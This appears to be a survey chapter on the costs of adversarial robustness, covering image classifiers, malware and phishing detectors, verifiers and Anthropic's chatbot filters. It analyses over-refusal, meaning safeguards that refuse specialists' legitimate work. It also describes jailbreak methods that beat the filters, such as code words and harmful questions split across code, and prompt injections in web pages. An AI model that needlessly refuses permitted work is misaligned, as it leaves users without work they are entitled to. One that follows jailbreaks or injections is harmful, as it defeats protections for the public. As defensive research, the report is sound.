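*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) suggests that this improvement has a ceiling. It used higher-quality generated images and more computation to raise accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack to 73.71%, three points above the previous best, but its projections still level off below 100%. People also mislabelled many of the attacked images that the network got wrong. This is consistent with the measurements of Yang and colleagues, because the perturbation set around a blurry picture of a frog may include images that nobody could recognise, even if it includes no picture of another animal from the dataset. Some of the missing robust accuracy is therefore due to a fault in the test, which requires a correct label for images that no longer have a clear one.

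### Losses on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Papers on robust models rarely report how accurate an ordinary model would have been. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models from the RobustBench ranking with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. On CIFAR-10, the robust models' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 percentage points with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, and 3.5 points with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5. The average loss was 8.5 points on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. For about half of the models, Bunzel had no published figure for the exact design and used the figure for a related design.

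The table compares the most robust models in that ranking with some of the best certified results. The certified ℓ2 figures come from Hu and colleagues, and the certified ℓ∞ figures come from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. Each row describes a different network, except for the three certified ℓ2 rows for CIFAR-10, which describe the same one.

| Images and attacker's limit | Kind of model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
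|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no attack | Ordinary, common design | 96.0% | | |
| CIFAR-10, no attack | Ordinary, best listed | 99.5% | | |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Attack-tested | 93.6% | 75.3% | |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Certified | 53.7% | | 35.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 2/255 | Certified | 79.2% | | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | Attack-tested | 95.5% | 87.3% | |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.42 | Certified | 92.7% | | 55.8% |
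| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.28 | Certified | 92.7% | | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.14 | Certified | 92.7% | | 81.7% |
| ImageNet, no attack | Ordinary, median of matched designs | 83.1% | | |
| ImageNet, no attack | Ordinary, best listed | 91.0% | | |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | Attack-tested | 78.8% | 62.1% | |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 0.14 | Certified | 57.0% | | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 1.0 | Certified | 41.0% | | 22.4% |

These standings are incomplete. The newest model Bunzel found in RobustBench dates from 2024. The 35.8% for CIFAR-10 is probably not the highest certified figure at that limit, since *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls Lipschitz-based methods the clear leaders there. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier had already reached 37% certified accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 1.0, though its guarantees hold only with a stated level of confidence.

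The choice of ordinary model also changes the apparent loss in accuracy. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the ranking is 5.9 points less accurate than the best ordinary model but only 2.4 points less accurate than the common design in the table. For the ℓ2 limit, the most robust model is 0.2 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart, but that counterpart is a smaller network, so the comparison doesn't show that the loss has disappeared. The gap has narrowed. On ImageNet, the mean clean accuracy of new robust models rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024, while the best ordinary model improved from 87.5% to 91.0%.

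### Certified and attack-tested figures

At the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, the table shows 75.3% accuracy under attack and 35.8% certified accuracy, a difference of 39.4 points before rounding. At least 21.6 of those points come from the certified network's low clean accuracy, because mislabeled images can't count toward certified accuracy. Training the network to keep its interval bounds tight makes it lose some useful ways of telling images apart. A better verifier could recover at most the remaining 17.9 points, and only if the network is robust on every image that it labels correctly but that isn't yet certified.

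The certified ℓ2 network for CIFAR-10 has a clean accuracy of 92.7%, close to that of an ordinary network. But its scores together have a Lipschitz constant of 1, so certifying a radius of 0.42 requires a gap of about 0.6 between the two highest scores. An image with a smaller gap gets no certificate at that radius, even if no attack within it could succeed.

The attack-tested figures may also be too high, because AutoAttack may have missed some attacks that would have succeeded. The true values for the two kinds of model are therefore probably closer together than those in the table, though nobody knows by how much.

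*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports both robustness under attack and certified accuracy for the same smoothed detector. Robustness under attack was higher in every comparison, by as much as 30 points. Part of the difference arises because the attack figure covers only inputs that the detector labelled correctly before the attack, while certified accuracy covers all inputs.

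The certificates also used only 200 noisy copies of each input. With σ = 0.25 and 99.9% confidence, a unanimous vote can certify a radius of at most about 0.46 with 200 copies, compared with about 0.95 with 100,000. The attacks were weak because the testers designed them on a different model and then tried them on the detector. A stronger attack would probably have narrowed the gap.

### Noise and radius in smoothing

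With randomized smoothing, the developer chooses the trade-off by setting the noise level σ. The certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p), where p is the winning label's share of the votes. Raising σ usually lowers p, because the network recognises fewer of the noisy copies. Suppose the correct label for an image gets 99% of the votes at σ = 0.25, 90% at σ = 0.5 and 70% at σ = 1. The radii are 0.58, 0.64 and 0.52. Beyond some point, extra noise makes the radius smaller. If there is so much noise that another label wins the vote, the smoothed classifier gets the unaltered image wrong, which lowers clean accuracy.

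A developer who needs a particular radius has little freedom in choosing σ. Certifying a radius of 1 requires the winning label to get 84.1% of the votes at σ = 1, 97.7% at σ = 0.5, and 99.997% at σ = 0.25. Sampling 100,000 copies cannot establish that last percentage with 99.9% confidence.

Brau and colleagues give a version of the formula that also uses the runner-up's share of the votes:

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

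If the winner has 60% and the runner-up 40%, counting the runner-up's votes gives the same radius as the simpler formula, about 0.13 at σ = 0.5. If the remaining 40% is split among several classes and the runner-up has only 10%, the radius is about 0.38. When there are many classes, counting the runner-up's votes can therefore recover some of the radius lost to noise.

The network also has to learn to cope with noise. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists results of earlier methods on CIFAR-10 in the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. The best method certified 69.8% of images at a radius of 0.5 and 29.2% at a radius of 3. Without noise in training, the same method certified only about 10% at every radius, which is what guessing among ten classes would achieve.

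Other certified methods require a similar choice. Hu and colleagues trained separate ImageNet networks for ℓ2 radii of 0.14 and 1.0. The network for the larger radius scored 16 points lower in clean accuracy.

### Pareto fronts

Since improving either clean accuracy or robustness often worsens the other, NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks, recommends comparing defences on a Pareto plot. Each model is a point, with accuracy on one axis and robustness on the other. A model is on the Pareto front if no other model is better on one measure without being worse on the other, and a buyer can ignore every model that isn't on the front.

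Hu and colleagues' results for networks trained without generated images are a good example. Their certified figures are for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 0.42.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | On the front? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 71.6% | 49.0% | Yes |
| SLL | 73.3% | 47.1% | Yes |
| LiResNet | 81.0% | 42.9% | No, the smaller LipNeXt is better on both |
| LipNeXt, smaller | 81.5% | 45.9% | Yes |
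| BRONet | 81.6% | 42.5% | No, the larger LipNeXt is better on both |
| LipNeXt, larger | 85.0% | 43.3% | Yes |

A buyer can't tell from the plot which of the four remaining networks to choose. Moving from the larger LipNeXt to AOL raises certified accuracy by 5.7 points but lowers clean accuracy by 13.4. NIST says that in most cases there is no mathematically best trade-off, and leaves organisations to set their own priorities. Switching from any of the six networks to the LipNeXt trained with generated images would improve both measures, to 92.7% clean and 55.8% certified accuracy. NIST calls such a change a Pareto improvement.

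Training methods usually have settings that shift the balance between clean accuracy and robustness, so comparing methods at one setting each can mislead. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) tunes several methods and compares the full range of trade-offs each can reach. In one test, plain interval training was best for users who put clean accuracy first, and two newer methods, SABR and MTL-IBP, were best for those who wanted more certificates. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ limit of 2/255, all the best trade-offs came from the two newer methods.

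A designer can choose a point on the front by estimating how many inputs will be attacks. Yang and colleagues point out that a self-driving car mostly meets ordinary street signs, so its designer may be tempted to give up robustness for accuracy. In the earlier table, the common CIFAR-10 design has 96.0% clean accuracy, and ordinary networks get almost nothing right under attack. The most robust model gets 93.6% right on clean inputs and 75.3% under attack. If all errors do equal harm, the robust model is the better choice once attacks exceed about 3% of inputs, because it then makes fewer errors overall. Errors rarely do equal harm, and if a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the threshold falls to about 0.03%.

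### Unequal losses across classes

Average robust accuracy can hide classes that remain easy to attack. *GF-Score* (2026) cites work by Benz and colleagues in which robust accuracy varied by more than 30 percentage points between classes of the same dataset. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) describes earlier findings that adversarial training can raise average robustness while creating severe differences between groups in both clean accuracy and robustness.

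*Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) reports that the classes tend to fall into two clusters, one robust and one weak, and leaves the cause to future research. If five of ten equally common classes had 75% robust accuracy and the other five had 45%, the average would be 60%, although no class would have that accuracy. An attacker who could choose which class to attack would face 45% robust accuracy.

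Researchers have tried giving weak classes more weight in training, adjusting the strength of the training attacks for each class, and training directly for the worst class. These methods can help the weakest class, but some lower the average. Yang and colleagues note that the average can also hide poor results on a rare class, which in security is usually the malicious one.

### An invented detector

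In this invented example, a company's detector checks 1,000,000 events a day, of which 100 are attacks. Ten of those attacks are evasive, meaning someone has altered them to get past the detector. Hardening the detector against evasion raises detection of evasive attacks from 20% to 70%, but it lowers detection of ordinary attacks from 95% to 93% and raises the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.3%.

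| Per day | Original detector | Hardened detector |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Ordinary attacks caught, of 90 | 85.5 | 83.7 |
| Evasive attacks caught, of 10 | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| All attacks caught, of 100 | 87.5 | 90.7 |
| Share of alerts that are real attacks | 8.0% | 2.9% |

The hardened detector catches 3.2 more attacks a day and raises 2,000 more alerts. At five minutes each, the extra alerts take 167 hours, or about 52 hours of work for every additional attack caught. The extra alerts far outnumber the extra catches because the 0.2-point rise in the false positive rate applies to nearly a million harmless events, while the 50-point rise in the detection of evasive attacks applies to only ten attacks.

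With fewer evasive attacks, hardening can reduce the total caught. If e of the 100 attacks are evasive, the hardened detector catches 0.5e more of those but misses 0.02(100 − e) more of the others. The two are equal at e = 3.8, so hardening lowers the total when the evasive share is below about 4%. If an evasive attack does five times as much damage as an ordinary one, the break-even share falls to 0.8%. The company also can't assume today's share will last, because attackers who learn that evasion works will use it more.

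The company could bring false positives back to 0.1% by raising the hardened detector's alert threshold, but it would then catch fewer attacks of both kinds. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) therefore recommends comparing detectors at the same false-positive rate. It also uses the same malware to attack every detector, and includes only files that all of them caught before the attack. If each detector were tested on the files it caught itself, one that missed the difficult files would get an easier test. However, the shared set contains mostly files that are easy to detect.

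### Malware and phishing detectors

Published detectors lose between zero and several points of accuracy on ordinary inputs, but many of the tests can't show whether a company could tolerate the false alarms.

*One Detector Fits All* (2025) studies malicious software packages like those attackers upload to public code libraries. Its best initial detector caught 95.27% of them at a false-positive rate of 1%, but only 24.3% of packages whose code the attacker had obfuscated. Those figures are close to the invented detector's 95% and 20%. Adversarial training raised overall detection by roughly one point, so hardening need not reduce ordinary detection. A false-positive rate of 1% would still mean 10,000 false alarms per million harmless packages.

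*Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) reports a clean accuracy of 91.0% for its defence, 0.4 points below the undefended detector. The defence caught more unaltered malware than adversarial training did (93.0% compared with 91.8%), but attacks on it succeeded more often (34.4% compared with 28.6%). Overall accuracy is also a poor guide to false alarms. If half of the test files were harmless, 91.0% accuracy and 93.0% detection would imply a false-positive rate of 11%, far too high for a system that checks a million events a day.

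Small tests on harmless inputs have a similar weakness. *Clouding the Mirror* (2026) tests a defence for phishing detectors built on language models, which attackers can mislead with prompt injections hidden in a web page. It measures false positives on 250 legitimate but little-known websites and finds no material harm with the more capable models. This is useful evidence against a large increase in false positives, but a test of this size could not detect a rise from 0.1% to 0.3%, which would change the expected number of false positives from 0.25 to 0.75.

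A developer can also limit which evidence the detector uses. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) combines features that attackers can't freely change with a score that never falls as those features increase. An attacker who can only add material to a file therefore can't clear a malicious file by adding harmless code. For the same reason, the detector can't use signs of legitimacy to clear an unusual but harmless program. The paper's experiments show a trade-off between robustness and detection. *More Is Never Less* (2026) measures the performance of another detector of this type over 30 months without attacks, as a baseline for how much security reduces performance. This is better than a single test because malware changes and each monthly retraining can alter both accuracy and robustness.

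*RoMA* (2025) is a clear exception to the usual loss of accuracy. Its adversarially trained model, which traces malware to its makers, had the highest clean accuracy of all the models compared. A buyer should therefore measure the loss instead of assuming one, though a single result doesn't show that robustness generally comes without a loss of accuracy.

Sometimes better training can't make a model more robust. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) examines detectors that use features of websites and score almost perfectly on ordinary tests. It assigns a cost to each change an attacker could make. The median cost of evading the detector was 2 for every type of model, and more than 80% of the lowest-cost successful evasions relied on the same three features. If a single low-cost change is enough to disguise a given share of phishing pages, no classifier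 using the same features can raise the cost of evasion on those pages. In that case, accepting more false alarms from a hardened model wouldn't help, and the defender would have to replace the low-cost features with ones that cost more to fake.

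## What robustness costs in computing, testing and upkeep

A defender who accepts some loss of accuracy still has to pay for computing and staff. Some of these costs arise once, when a developer trains or tests a model, and others arise with every query.

### Training

In ordinary training, each batch of images needs one forward pass through the network to get its answers and one backward pass to get the gradient for adjusting the weights. Adversarial training also alters the images by projected gradient descent, and each step of this attack needs another forward and backward pass. Training with K attack steps therefore takes about K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. With the seven steps that Mądry and colleagues used, a network that normally trains in one day takes about eight.

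The same factor applies every time the owner retrains. If ordinary retraining of a malware detector costs $500 a month, seven attack steps raise that to $4,000, which adds $42,000 a year.

Developers can reduce the computation to twice that of ordinary training by generating each attack in a single step from a random starting point. "Free" adversarial training reduces it further by using each backward pass both to adjust the weights and to alter the images. It repeats each batch several times but makes fewer rounds through the data, so the total computation stays close to that of ordinary training.

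Single-step training is prone to a failure called catastrophic overfitting. Partway through training, the network's accuracy against a multi-step attack can suddenly fall to almost zero, while its accuracy against the single-step attack stays high. A developer who tracks only the single-step figure won't notice. Developers can catch the collapse by running a multi-step attack on a few hundred images at regular intervals, which takes little computation, and then go back to an earlier copy of the network.

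Certified networks can take less computation to train. Gowal and colleagues estimate that interval bounds add the equivalent of about two ordinary runs of the network, so training takes roughly three times as much computation as usual. Randomized smoothing only adds noise to the training images, which takes almost no extra computation, but it makes every later query take more.

The best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 had risen from 44% to 71% in about six years, but adversarial training also gains less from extra computation than standard training does. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) found this in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* by deriving scaling laws, which predict a model's performance from the computation used to train it. They also had trouble reproducing some of the best methods exactly, so a team that copies a published method should plan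 for several training runs.

Some of the earlier computation was used inefficiently. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* concludes that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of compute used to train it. With the same training compute, a network with 79 million parameters scored one percentage point higher under AutoAttack than the old one with 267 million. The smaller network also needs less compute to run, which matters more than the training compute if it handles millions of queries. Setting the new record still took 500 million training samples, while CIFAR-10 itself has 50,000 training images.

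### Proofs

The best public evidence on what verifiers can handle comes from an annual competition. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report results for seven tools. Each case consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit. The tools ran on rented machines of equal cost, and each set of cases could take at most six hours in total.

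The table shows results for the winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound.

| Networks | Parameters | Cases | Proved safe | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Malware classifiers | 0.1–1.5 million | 150 | 131 | 19 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | About 70,000 | 200 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
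| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 200 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 45 | 0 | 43 | 2 |
| VGG-16 (ImageNet photographs) | 138 million | 18 | 17 | 1 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The tool settled every case for VGG-16, but in some of them the attacker could change only a single pixel. It left more than a third of the cases unsettled for vision transformers about 2,000 times smaller, even though the attacker could change each colour value by only one step out of 255. The attention layers in those networks are much harder to bound tightly than ReLUs.

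The team behind α,β-CROWN proposed the sets for CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and the vision transformers and removed many easy cases from them, so a tool would leave a smaller share undecided on ordinary test images than on these sets. The time limit for these three sets was 100 seconds per case. At that limit, checking 10,000 test images would take up to 278 hours on one machine. A developer can run that check once per model version, but few services could make each user wait 100 seconds for a proof.

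The best tool settled all 150 malware cases, which looks encouraging. But Kaulen and colleagues had not yet received a description of those cases, so a buyer can't tell from their report which changes to a malicious file the proofs cover.

Verifiers also need testing. In one set, every case had a hidden counterexample, so any claimed proof revealed a bug in the verifier. The winner found all 50 counterexamples, but two other tools wrongly claimed 12 and 18 proofs. A careful team would run a second verifier and budget for the staff time. Several tools also need commercial software licences. The tools' developers chose the settings, so a security team without their expertise may get worse results. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) listed the next competition for July 2026, so newer tools may already do better.

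### Noisy copies

With randomized smoothing, computing time depends on how many noisy copies the defender classifies. If all n copies get the same label, and the defender accepts a 0.1% chance of a false certificate, the lower bound on the winning label's share is 0.001^(1/n). The table gives the resulting radii for σ = 0.5 and the time needed on an imagined machine that classifies 1,000 copies a second.

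| Copies | Lower bound on the vote share | Certified ℓ2 radius | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.75 | 0.1 seconds |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 1.23 | 1 second |
| 10,000 | 99.93% | 1.60 | 10 seconds |
| 100,000 | 99.993% | 1.91 | 100 seconds |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9993% | 2.17 | 17 minutes |

Going from 1,000 to 100,000 copies takes 100 times as much computing and multiplies the radius by about 1.5 when all the copies get the same label. If 90% of them get the winning label, the radius rises only from about 0.56 to 0.63.

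A defender who needs only a radius of 0.5 could therefore start with 1,000 copies and take more only if those aren't enough. Checking twice gives two chances of a false certificate, so the defender should split the 0.1% risk evenly between the checks.

Smoothing is easy to spread over many machines because each copy can be classified independently. A hundred machines can each classify 1,000 copies and send back only their vote counts. The total computation stays the same, but the user waits one second instead of 100.

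Bound propagation is harder to split up because the bounds for each layer depend on those for the layers before it. Straight-line bounds also need a lot of memory. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. If a layer has 100,000 neurons and the verifier stores how each one depends on each colour value, it stores 15 billion numbers, which take up about 60 gigabytes. The largest graphics card available in the competition had 24 gigabytes of memory. Good software exploits the network's structure to avoid storing much of this, and plain intervals need only two numbers per neuron. Branch and bound can work on several cases at once, but memory limits how many because each case has its own bounds.

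### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published costs for two generations of filters that protect its chatbots. All the figures for them in this part are Anthropic's own.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first generation. The developers write a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. It might permit explanations of high-school chemistry and forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model uses the list to generate harmless and harmful conversations, and the developers add translations, rewordings and jailbreaks. They then train two classifiers on this material: one checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the reply as the chatbot writes it and can cut it off.

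In a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the prototype without finding a universal jailbreak. But it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable as a product.

Anthropic then built a version with smaller classifiers, which added 23.7% to computing costs. The paper's human testing did not cover this version, but in automated tests it reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, an increase too small to be statistically significant.

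Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that in a public test in February 2025, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours attacking a version built to block help with chemical weapons. It held for five days, and then four participants got answers to all eight forbidden questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor to the old pair of filters. Attackers had beaten those filters by scattering a harmful question across harmless-looking code, or by having the chatbot use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents. A classifier that reads only the reply can easily miss the meaning. The new "exchange" classifier reads the reply together with the prompt, but it used 50% more computing power than the old pair.

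Cunningham and colleagues then reduced the computation needed by screening conversations first. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of values inside the protected chatbot, scores each conversation, and only suspicious ones go to the larger classifier. The probe adds very little work because the chatbot has already computed those values to write its reply. For one 27-billion-parameter model, they estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

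An earlier version screened every conversation with a small language model, which used a third as much compute as the larger classifier and passed about 10% of conversations on to it. The total was 43% of the compute needed to run the larger classifier on everything. The probe uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5% of conversations, so the total falls to about 5.5%, roughly an eighth of what the earlier version used.

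| System | Computing cost (first-generation design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per million attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation design | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Exchange classifiers, small language model as screen | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system, probe as screen | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The final system's 3.5 means that it uses 3.5% as much computing as the old filters. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this adds about 1% to the chatbot's own computing. It also claims an 87% drop in refusals, based on comparing 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, but those figures measure different things. The 0.38% was an increase over a chatbot without filters, while the 0.05% is the share of all queries that the new filters flagged during a month of running in the background. Compared with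 the first-generation design in the same table, refusals fell by just under a third.

The evidence for greater robustness is weak, and much weaker than the evidence for the cost saving. Testers made about 198,000 attempts on the final system over 1,736 hours and found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. At the first-generation rate, they would have found 3.7 such vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with the language-model screen, using automated tools and a lot of effort. FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 is independent evidence that Anthropic's protections work well together, but it doesn't isolate the classifiers' contribution.

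Only someone with access to a model's internal values can add a probe. A company that uses a chatbot through another firm's service has to rely on that firm's filters or pay for separate ones.

### Refusals of legitimate work

Security specialists often complain that safeguards obstruct their work, for example when an analyst needs a chatbot to explain a piece of malware.

This complaint can be valid even when the overall refusal rate is low, because a few users may receive most of the refusals. Suppose a service refuses 0.05% of all queries. If specialists send 0.1% of the queries and receive half of the refusals, the service refuses a quarter of their queries.

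Anthropic's results suggest that needless refusals cluster in subjects close to those a filter targets. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in refusals was more noticeable for chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than separate classifiers did. But both sets of filters target chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so we can't use their refusal rates to estimate how much work a penetration tester would lose.

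The complaint is plausible, and a buyer can test it with little effort by collecting a few hundred prompts from staff and counting refusals before signing a contract and after each update. A developer could also apply looser filters to verified specialists, but someone would have to verify them, and a stolen specialist account would become more useful to an attacker.

### Longer reasoning

Some language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and a developer can let them reason for longer. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested how this affected attacks on two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini. For many kinds of attack, the success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. The models had no adversarial training for these tasks, and the method doesn't require the developer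 to know what kind of attack to expect. But the paper reports important exceptions, where longer reasoning didn't help.

Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found similar benefits in smaller open models, but only when attackers couldn't see the reasoning. When attackers could see it, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. One likely reason is that forbidden information has more chances to appear in a longer text. Hiding the reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem, because attackers may be able to extract the hidden text, or a model may use tools while it reasons.

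*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) argues that extra reasoning helps most when an attacked input resembles the model's training data, so models that are already robust gain more. It found that less robust models also benefited when the attacks were weaker. If the argument holds generally, longer reasoning can't replace robust training.

The models in these studies are now old, but the costs still arise in the same way. A defender can't tell in advance which queries are attacks, so every query gets the longer reasoning. Raising the average from 500 to 2,000 tokens quadruples the cost of reasoning, whereas Anthropic's filters add about 1%. Longer reasoning is therefore an expensive defence unless it also improves ordinary answers enough to justify the cost.

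### Red teams and retesting

Anthropic paid $95,000 for an estimated 4,720 hours of attacks on its first prototype, or about $20 an hour. The likely range is 3,242 to 7,417 hours, which would put the rate between $13 and $29. For the public test, it paid $55,000 in prizes, or about $15 an hour.

These rates are low because bounties pay for results rather than hours worked. They also leave out the work of Anthropic's staff, who had to choose participants from 800 applicants and investigate the reports. One apparent universal jailbreak came from a fault in the surrounding software, which let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged a reply. Many of the best-scoring reports exploited the automated grading, for example with very long answers that happened to contain the right terms.

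Anthropic's maximum reward for a universal jailbreak was $15,000 for the prototype. It rose to $25,000 in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* and then to $35,000 in *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026). The programmes cover different systems and questions, so the increase doesn't prove that jailbreaks have become harder to find.

The current programme runs continuously and gives accepted participants free access to the classifiers on Anthropic's most advanced model. Each new release therefore gets some outside testing, but only as much as participants choose to do. Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers jailbreaks even after Anthropic has fixed them.

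A company can save time on retesting by replaying old attacks after each update. Cunningham and colleagues used about 7,000 saved conversations from human testers to compare classifiers. Replays can reveal old weaknesses that an update has reopened, but not new ones it has created. Fresh human testing takes far more time. Repeating the 1,736-hour test for four releases a year would take nearly 7,000 hours, or about four people working full time.

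The defences need maintenance too. A probe reads the internal values of one model, so the developer has to train a new probe for each new model. Any change to a network's weights invalidates its certificates, so the developer has to run the verifier again.

### What firms do

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry*. How many defences their organisations had depended on whether they had been exposed to threats or expected to become a target. Firms may therefore wait until they are attacked, or expect to be, before they pay for defences. Firms with more defences may also notice more attacks, which would produce the same pattern. People who already knew about machine-learning security perceived the threats differently, so some firms may lack defences because nobody there knows the risks.

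Interview evidence tends to come from organisations with more reason than most to care about security. *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020) drew on 28 organisations, 22 of them in security-sensitive fields such as finance and healthcare, and none were startups. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites an interview study whose title quotes a practitioner: "Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy".

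Most of these surveys predate today's chatbots, and the one by Grosse and colleagues covers which defences firms have, not what they spend on them. A security team that wants a budget will have to calculate it from its own numbers of queries, releases and test hours.

| Cost | Who usually pays | When | What makes it rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Model developer | Each training run, at about K + 1 times the ordinary cost | More attack steps, larger networks, frequent retraining |
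| Interval-based certified training | Model developer | Each training run, at about three times the ordinary cost | Larger networks, frequent retraining |
| Verification | Developer or outside tester | Once per model version, for each test input | Networks that are hard to bound, larger perturbation sets, longer time limits |
| Randomized smoothing | Whoever runs the model | Every query | More noisy copies, larger required radius |
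| Filters on a chatbot | Whoever runs the chatbot | Every query, plus training for each new model | Larger classifiers, more conversations passed on for a second check |
| Longer reasoning | Whoever runs the chatbot, or customers who pay per token | Every query | More reasoning tokens |
| Needless refusals | Users, especially specialists | Every refused query | Stricter filters, work close to forbidden topics |
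| Red teaming and bounties | Developer or buyer | Each release, or continuously | More releases, more skilled testers, larger rewards |
| Upkeep | Developer and whoever runs the system | Continuously | New attacks, changes to the model or its tools |
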